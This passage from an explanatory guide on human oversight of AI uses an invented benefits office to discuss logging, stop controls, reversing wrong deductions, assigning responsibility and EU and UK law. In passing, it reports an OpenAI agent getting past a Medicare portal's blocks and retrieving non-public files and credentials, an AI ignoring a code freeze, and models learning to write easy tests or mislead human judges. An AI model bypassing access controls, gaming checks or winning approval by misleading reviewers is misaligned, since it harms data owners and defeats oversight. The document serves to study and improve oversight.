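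A complete record contains the claimant's income, her rent arrears and the note of a private phone call. More people can usually read a log than a case file, because technicians and the supplier use the log to find faults. The office can keep the sensitive documents in the case file and put only a reference and a hash in the log. A technician can then see that the reviewer opened the phone note, but not what the claimant said.

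This also lets the office delete the phone note when it has to without breaking the hash chain, because the chain contains only the note's hash. But short content is easy to guess from its hash. A laptop can hash all 6,000 combinations of 1 to 100 euros and 1 to 60 months in an instant and find the one that matches. The software should add a long random number to each item before hashing it, store that number with the item and delete both together.

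The log also tracks reviewers minute by minute. Managers need some of this information, for instance to notice when someone approves fraud referrals in under a minute. But if the office ranks reviewers by their review times, they will learn to rush or to leave files open, whichever improves their rank, and the times will no longer show how they work. The log should record when a reviewer opens and closes a file and which documents they open, but not keystrokes or webcam images. Managers can work with totals and look at a named person's records only when there is a specific warning sign.

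Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before they become subject to a high-risk AI system at work. It is debatable whether a reviewer who uses such a system is "subject" to it, but the office should still tell its reviewers what it logs, because they would find out at the first disputed decision.

Storage costs almost nothing. At one megabyte per record, 2,000 records a month take up 48 gigabytes in two years. Staff time costs more. If linking the outcome takes two minutes for each of the 500 deductions and fraud referrals, it adds nearly 17 hours a month, or about 670 euros at 40 euros an hour.

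The office can keep the full record for those 500 files. For the 1,500 waivers and instalment plans, it can keep a shorter one with the proposal, the versions, the test results and the executed call. It needs these short records to notice when the AI starts to favour one action across many files. According to the draft previewed by iTeh Standards, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. The office could start with more fields than it expects to need, and after a year delete those that nobody has used in an appeal, test or audit.

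## Stopping, reversing and learning from wrong decisions

When an appeal reveals that the benefits office took too much from a claimant, an officer can use the decision record to trace the mistake. The office then has to repay her and find out whether the same fault has harmed anyone else. (The office and all its figures are still invented.)

### Four ways to intervene

A draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has separate headings for four interventions: disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition". A committee of the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC is responsible for it. The German standards body DIN published its edition of the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Only the contents list is free, and the full CEN-CENELEC draft costs at least 105.20 euros. The draft's definitions may differ from the ordinary meanings in this table.

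| Intervention | What the person does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Leaves the proposal unused | The reviewer ignores a fraud referral, and the debt stays as it is |
| Override | Puts another decision in its place | The reviewer sets instalments of 45 euros instead of a deduction of 75 |
| Reverse | Undoes an action already taken | An officer cancels a deduction and refunds the money |
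| Move to a safe state | Stops the system as a whole | A manager halts all new recoveries |

The office counts both disregarded and replaced proposals in its override rate, because both depart from what the AI proposed. But a disregarded proposal, unlike a replaced one, leaves the debt unresolved, so somebody has to return to it.

The office needs to choose its safe state in advance. In a sensible safe state, benefits continue, no new recovery starts, and a manager can pause existing deductions by type. Switching everything off would stop benefit payments too. Switching off only the AI would do too little, because the payment system would keep taking deductions under plans that reviewers had already approved. A hospital's drug pump needs a different safe state, because stopping the drug could kill the patient.

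Any reviewer should be able to trigger the stop, but only a manager should be able to lift it. A needless stop delays some repayments by a few days, while a reviewer who has to wait for permission may be too late to stop the next payment run. The stop also has to be built into the software that carries out actions, because an AI can fail to follow an instruction to stop, as Replit's did during a code freeze.

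### Correcting a rule that harmed 120 people

On 1 July, the office switched to version 34 of its limits. The law protects 800 euros of a claimant's monthly income, but the new version counted as income a housing supplement that goes straight to the landlord. One woman had 850 euros to live on and a supplement of 250 euros, so the software put her income at 1,100 euros. It allowed a deduction of 100 euros, which left her with 750 euros to live on.

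An officer detects the fault only on 30 September, while handling her appeal. The draft standard's contents list distinguishes retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, and an alert would have worked well here. If the payment system had warned staff whenever a deduction left someone with less than 800 euros in hand, they would have noticed the fault in August. The alert would need to calculate that amount independently, or it would repeat the error in the limit.

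The manager stops the harm before anyone knows the full cause. She suspends all 150 deductions that reviewers approved under version 34 for people with a housing supplement and puts version 33 back in force. The deductions average 70 euros a month each, so the suspension postpones 10,500 euros of repayments a month, which the office can still collect later.

Next, the office has to find every affected case. Reviewers approved 1,100 deductions under version 34, and the office can list them by the version number in each record. Of the 150 suspended deductions, recalculation shows that 120 took people below 800 euros. The other 950 may still include someone whose supplement appears only in a scanned letter. If an officer checks a random 60 of them and finds no errors, about 5% of the 950, or 47 people, could still be affected. If the officer checks 300 and finds no errors, that falls to about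 1%, which is nine or ten people. The officer also has to check instalment plans and waiting proposals that relied on the same income figure.

The office then undoes what it can. Forty of the wrong deductions date from each of July, August and September, and the first payment falls in the month after approval. The September group has not paid yet, so the office only has to cancel their plans. The August group has paid once and the July group twice. These 120 payments were on average 50 euros too high, so the refunds come to 6,000 euros.

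With the same pattern over n full months, 40n people would be affected and the refunds would come to

1,000 × n × (n − 1) euros

After six months the total would be 30,000 euros, five times as much as after three, because new people keep joining while the earlier ones go on paying.

A refund may reduce the claimant's next payment if the benefits software counts it as income, so it should go through the limits like any other action, under the same decision identifier. The refund also doesn't cover bank charges or late fees on the rent, so the office should offer to pay those too and phone the people with rent arrears first.

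The office should write immediately to all 150 people whose deductions the manager suspended. If it waits until the investigation is complete, people may keep cutting back on food to cover a deduction that it has already paused. The first letter can explain that the office has paused the deduction because it may be too high. A second can give the result, any refund and a way to claim further losses.

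The office has to explain both the error and why nobody caught it. The income formula was wrong. Before the switch, staff had run version 34 on old files, but they checked only for sound deductions it refused, not for unlawful ones it now allowed. Reviewers saw a green tick and a total income, with no breakdown.

The office corrects the formula and changes the screen to show what the claimant has left after rent. This is better than telling reviewers to be more careful, since software can check the sum every time. Before switching on the new version, staff run it on all 1,100 deductions. It should refuse the 120 and allow every deduction staff have found lawful, including the 30 that were suspended. The office then plants cases with a housing supplement to test whether reviewers use the new figure.

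### Preparing for reversal

Delayed execution protected the 40 people in the September group only because someone found the fault during the delay. If nobody checks anything during a delay, the same harm happens later.

A staged rollout limits how many people a new rule can reach. Suppose the office had first applied version 34 to 40 deductions and had an officer recalculate each one. About one in nine deductions was wrong, so the officer would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one error, and the office could have cancelled the deductions before the first payment. Staging is much less likely to catch rare faults. A fault that affects one deduction in 400 would appear in a stage of 40 only about 10% of the time.

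Backups help when the AI has changed or deleted data. But if it overwrites the recorded rent of 200 claimants on Monday and the office notices on Friday, restoring Sunday's copy of the whole database would also erase everyone else's correct work from that week. The office should store the old value with each change, so that it can restore those 200 figures alone. It also needs full copies that the AI's account can't alter, and staff should practise restoring them.

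Some actions can only be offset by a new one, which engineers call a compensating action. For a plan with several steps, the designer writes one for each step, and the software runs them in reverse order. If the AI corrected a claimant's rent, sent her a notice and started a deduction, the software would cancel and refund the deduction, send a letter withdrawing the notice, and then restore the old rent. If the designer can't write a compensating action for a step, that step needs approval before it runs, so it helps to design these actions early.

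None of these preparations can undo an eviction, a fraud investigator's call to an employer, or the disclosure of a secret. A person who copied a confidential file can delete the copy, but the owner can't be sure that no other copy exists.

### Eighty-eight days at Services Australia

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research public spending on skin medicines in Victoria, Australia. The model got past the blocks on a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the social services agency, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

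| Eastern Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

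The breach happened on 18 June, US time, the date given in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from that date to the email of 10 September, but the gap is 83 days when both events are dated in the same time zone. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts OpenAI's discovery of the breach on 11 August.

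The first 54 days are the easiest to excuse. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident in July, and the government's own systems had missed it too. But OpenAI then waited another 29 days before writing to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. If it had written on 12 August and the agency had reacted at the same speed, the portal would have gone offline on 17 August, closing a known way in four weeks sooner.

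The direct damage seems to have been small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise. The delay mainly added the risk that someone else would find the same way in.

The first notice, sent after a long wait, was also inaccurate. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI apologised for the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the statement at length. An agency that relied on the email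 might have left stolen credentials in use.

OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary hearing that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, new real-time monitoring let the company report another breach to New South Wales within 48 hours.

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Australia will make immediate reporting mandatory. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government should "consider" such a duty.

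The benefits office can put a deadline in its supplier's contract now, counted from the discovery of a fault rather than the end of the investigation. The contract should also name a person to phone, and that person needs a deputy.

### Training the AI on reviewers' decisions

All 120 wrong deductions are recorded as approved. If the supplier trains the next version of the AI on approvals, those deductions will count as successes. The office has to correct the labels before it shares the data. If the supplier has already used the uncorrected labels, the model may need correcting too.

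Reviewers' decisions are still worth learning from. When the reviewer replaced a 75-euro deduction with instalments of 45 euros, he produced two answers to the same file and showed which one he preferred. From many such pairs, the supplier can estimate a score R for each proposal, using the formula

P(reviewer prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

Reviewers should prefer a proposal that scores 2 points higher than another 88% of the time. The supplier then trains the AI to make high-scoring proposals. But the score, R, measures what reviewers prefer, so a proposal can score well despite flaws that reviewers tend to miss.

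In the earlier example, reviewers caught 15 of 25 harmful proposals in a month. Suppose those 15 contained wrong figures and the 10 they missed left out a document. Training might eliminate the wrong figures, because reviewers penalise them. Oversight would then have improved outcomes by reducing harmful proposals from 25 to 10, but the catch rate would fall from 60% to zero. If the AI then learned that leaving out documents wins approval, the number of harmful proposals would rise again, and so would the approval rate.

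In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues (2025) had a model write tests for a program and then the program itself. When they rewarded the model for passing its own tests, it learned to write easy ones. It didn't do this when an overseer's judgement of the tests determined its reward for writing them. The overseer was automated, however, so the experiment didn't test how well a tired person's approvals would work.

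*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human feedback made models more convincing to human judges but not more accurate. The judges had three to ten minutes per answer. After the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It could restore the old model, but it couldn't take back the advice people had already received.

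The benefits office should first ask whether a repeated override can become a rule, because a rule is easier to inspect than a retrained model. It should train on decisions that a second officer has checked, and exclude approvals that took less time than reading the file would. Planted cases should stay out of the training data, or they will no longer work as a test.

A rising approval rate doesn't show whether an update helped. If approvals rise from 93% to 97% while audits still find 5% of proposals harmful, the AI has probably become better at winning approval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful proposals from 5% to 2%, auditors need to check about 600 proposals from before the update and 600 from after it. It takes less work to run both versions on the same old files and have an officer judge only the proposals that differ, without knowing which version made them.

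## Who is responsible for an approved decision

When the benefits office takes too much from a claimant, it owes her a refund no matter whose mistake it was. It still has to work out who was responsible, because that determines who has to change something and whether the supplier should share the cost. The obvious candidate is the reviewer, since his name is on the approval, but he may have been the person least able to prevent the mistake. (The office, its staff and its figures are still invented.)

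### Five parties to one decision

A policy team writes the limits, a supplier provides the AI, and a manager sets the reviewer's workload. The reviewer approves a proposal, and a payments team carries it out. A workable rule is that each of them is responsible for the harm they could have prevented with the information, authority and time they had. Their shares of responsibility need not add up to 100%. If the policy team and the supplier could each have prevented a wrong deduction, neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

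Version 34 of the limits allowed a deduction that left the woman with less money than the law protects. The policy team is mainly responsible, because it counted her housing supplement as income and did not test for unlawful deductions. The reviewer saw only a total, so he had little chance of noticing the error. He would share the responsibility if the screen had shown that she would have 750 euros left.

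In another file, a man reported his new job in a typed email. The AI misreads the email as a change of address and proposes a fraud referral. The reviewer has 30 minutes for the file but approves the referral after 50 seconds without opening the email. The reviewer is mainly responsible for approving the referral, though the supplier is still responsible for the misreading. If the manager had given him far too many files to read properly, she would bear much more of the responsibility.

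A single miss does not prove that a reviewer was careless, because one who catches 90% of harmful referrals will still miss about one in a month with ten. The office can check how his colleagues did on similar planted cases, using the same screen and given the same amount of time. If they caught 18 of 20, the office should look at how he works. If they caught only six, the manager was relying on a review that usually fails. In either case, a reviewer who never opened the file has no excuse.

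Responsibility is hardest to assign when the AI's summary is misleading. A claimant writes that she can pay 75 euros a month until her employer cuts her hours in June. The AI's summary reads "agrees to pay 75 euros a month", and the reviewer approves a twelve-month plan. Suppose the supplier's tests had shown that its summaries drop such conditions in 4% of letters. If the supplier did not disclose that figure, it is mainly responsible. If it told the manager and she let reviewers keep working from summaries, she is mainly responsible. The reviewer shares responsibility if he had been told to open the letter and did not.

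| | Deduction under version 34 | Unread email | Misleading summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy team | Mainly responsible | Not responsible | Shares it if no rule required a check of the letter |
| Supplier | Not responsible if the AI applied the limits it was given | Answers for the misreading | Mainly responsible if it hid the fault |
| Manager | Shares it if she approved the tests | Mainly responsible if she left too little time | Mainly responsible if she knew of the fault |
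| Reviewer | Not responsible | Mainly responsible if he had time | Shares it if told to open the letter |
| Payments team | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible |

The payments team did what the reviewer approved in all three cases. It would be responsible if it had collected 750 euros a month instead of 75, or had kept collecting after a manager ordered it to stop.

People are always at least partly responsible for an AI's mistake, because they chose the AI, tested it and decided how far to rely on it. Before the first decision, the office should agree with its supplier on how to divide that responsibility, including which error rates the supplier has to disclose.

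### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven approach the question through control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they ask what it takes for people to control a machine when nobody directs its every action. Fischer and Ravizza's theory of free will holds that people are responsible for an act if it came from a decision process that was their own and responsive to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to systems of people and machines, and derive two conditions for such control.

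The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The office can test this by changing one fact that ought to matter. Under version 34, a claimant with 850 euros to live on and a 250-euro supplement got the same result as one with 1,100 euros to live on. The system did not respond to the reason for the limit, which is to leave people enough to live on.

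The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. That person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In the misleading summary case, the reviewer knows he is answerable but doesn't know that the AI drops conditions from letters. The office therefore meets the tracing condition only if someone else, such as the manager, understands both that the AI does this and that they can rightly be held responsible for the effects.

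An "approve" button does not by itself satisfy either condition, but a well-tested rule that waives debts under 40 euros could satisfy both without a person approving each waiver.

The theory is less helpful for dividing blame. One expert in the purchasing department could satisfy the tracing condition even if every reviewer misunderstands the AI. Tracking is also a matter of degree, and the theory sets no threshold for how responsive a system must be. The office can use the two conditions to check whether anyone is in control, but it still needs the division among the five parties to decide who is responsible for what.

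### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes what happens when nobody makes that division. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes this description from her 2019 paper.

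The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes up her idea in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on why human oversight fails. The paper includes the case of a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. US investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to keep its drivers attentive. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

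A person in a moral crumple zone can still be at fault, as the careless driver was. But an inquiry that examines only her conduct leaves the next driver with the same long stretches of nothing to do. The EDPS recommends asking why the system produced more alerts than a controller could handle, rather than why the controller missed one.

The closest real match to the benefits office is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the income people had reported to recover supposed welfare overpayments from 2016 to 2019. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management's targets rewarded volume.

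The EDPS presents this as a failure of the staff's intentions, which the targets had shaped. That gives too little weight to the people who designed the scheme. In the terms of the benefits office example, Robodebt is mostly a case of bad limits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights and treated the result as evidence of a debt, even for people whose work was irregular. A royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. A diligent employee might have stopped some notices but could not have made the method lawful.

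### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green takes the criticism further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm. The promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm, and when the algorithm fails, front-line staff take the blame instead of the agency and its supplier.

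Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. The EDPS also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and wants bans on systems that break the law or violate fundamental rights.

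Green's first claim is too general. It fits the testers who approved most of a coding agent's dangerous commands, but not the child welfare workers who corrected many wrong risk scores. His second claim holds even where reviewers do fairly well. If they stop 15 of 25 harmful proposals a month, the system still harms ten people, and the office might never have bought it without the promise of review.

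In a study the EDPS cites, the EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on AI advice in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. A reviewer employed by the office may well put the office's interests first too.

There is still a good case for naming a person who decides. Green's public review would examine how the AI performs across thousands of files, so it could never find the note of one claimant's phone call about her rent. A named decider can act on facts the rules don't cover. The claimant also has someone who must explain the decision to her and can reconsider it, which has some value even if the decision doesn't change.

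Having to answer for a decision can also improve it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave people a simulated flight task with an unreliable automated aid. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors from relying on the aid. But this is a laboratory result, and accountability can't help a reviewer who lacks the time or documents to do better.

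The office can adopt Green's proposal and still name a decider. It can name the reviewer for each file, along with the manager who approved the limits and the one who set the workload. Naming only the reviewer would be a mistake. If he had no power to change a proposal or no time to read the file, the office should name whoever put him in that position.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duties in a similar way. Under Article 14, the supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. Under Article 26(2), the office must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority,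 as well as the necessary support". Neither article imposes a duty on the reviewer.

An office can also take on the supplier's duties. If it sets a general-purpose chatbot to propose debt recoveries, Article 25 makes the office the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier must then give the office information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, adds fines for suppliers that fail to do so.

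Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second person check the first person's decision and having two people judge at the same time without knowing each other's answers. The word "separately" fits the second arrangement better, but the article doesn't expressly forbid the second person from seeing the first person's answer.

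Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards. Since human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, an organisation has a motive to hire someone who merely clicks "approve". In response, EU data protection authorities issued guidelines under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

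In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice further limited this way of avoiding responsibility. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have been left with a lender that could not explain the score and an agency that was not considered to have decided anything.

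The same reasoning could apply to the benefits office if its reviewers approve fraud referrals because the AI proposed them. Its application there is less certain because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and the Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much. The EDPS, whose paper offers no legal interpretation, suggests that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should treat the system as if it ran on its own.

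The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations. The Act also lets organisations automate more decisions than before, provided people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted.

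California's privacy regulator has the most concrete definition of human involvement. Under its rules on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The rules apply to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office in California.

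| | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Must have authority and be able to override | Competence and training | Must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Not mentioned |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the authorities' guidelines | Able to change the decision | Required | All relevant data | Not mentioned |
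| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's rules | Able to make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not mentioned |

None of these tests includes time, although time determined who was responsible for the unread email. Time may be part of the "necessary support" in Article 26(2), since nobody can analyse a file in 50 seconds. But none of these laws sets a minimum review time. The EDPS asks organisations to allow enough time and says the amount depends on how much judgement the decision needs.

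Reviewers can also have formal authority that they are not free to use. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. An office can show that its reviewers have real authority by recording what happened after they used it.

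### High risk with or without a reviewer

Adding a reviewer does not relieve the benefits office or its supplier of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which a reviewer does not change. Human involvement matters only as evidence for an exemption, for example that the AI does a narrow procedural task or only prepares a person's work. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The office's AI probably profiles claimants, because it evaluates each person's finances.

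A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by splitting the AI into one program that reads letters, one that calculates incomes and one that drafts proposals. In its draft, the European Commission treats such programs as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it treats AI agents that work together the same way. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, so the final text may differ.

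The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, the same dates as the logging duties. Both dates are confirmed in the amending regulation's new wording of Article 113. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so organisations should not count on another extension.

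Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an office in the EU can't wait until 2027 to give its reviewers real authority. The amending regulation also relaxes the AI Act's general training duty, so organisations now have to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. For high-risk systems, the office will still need reviewers with the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires.
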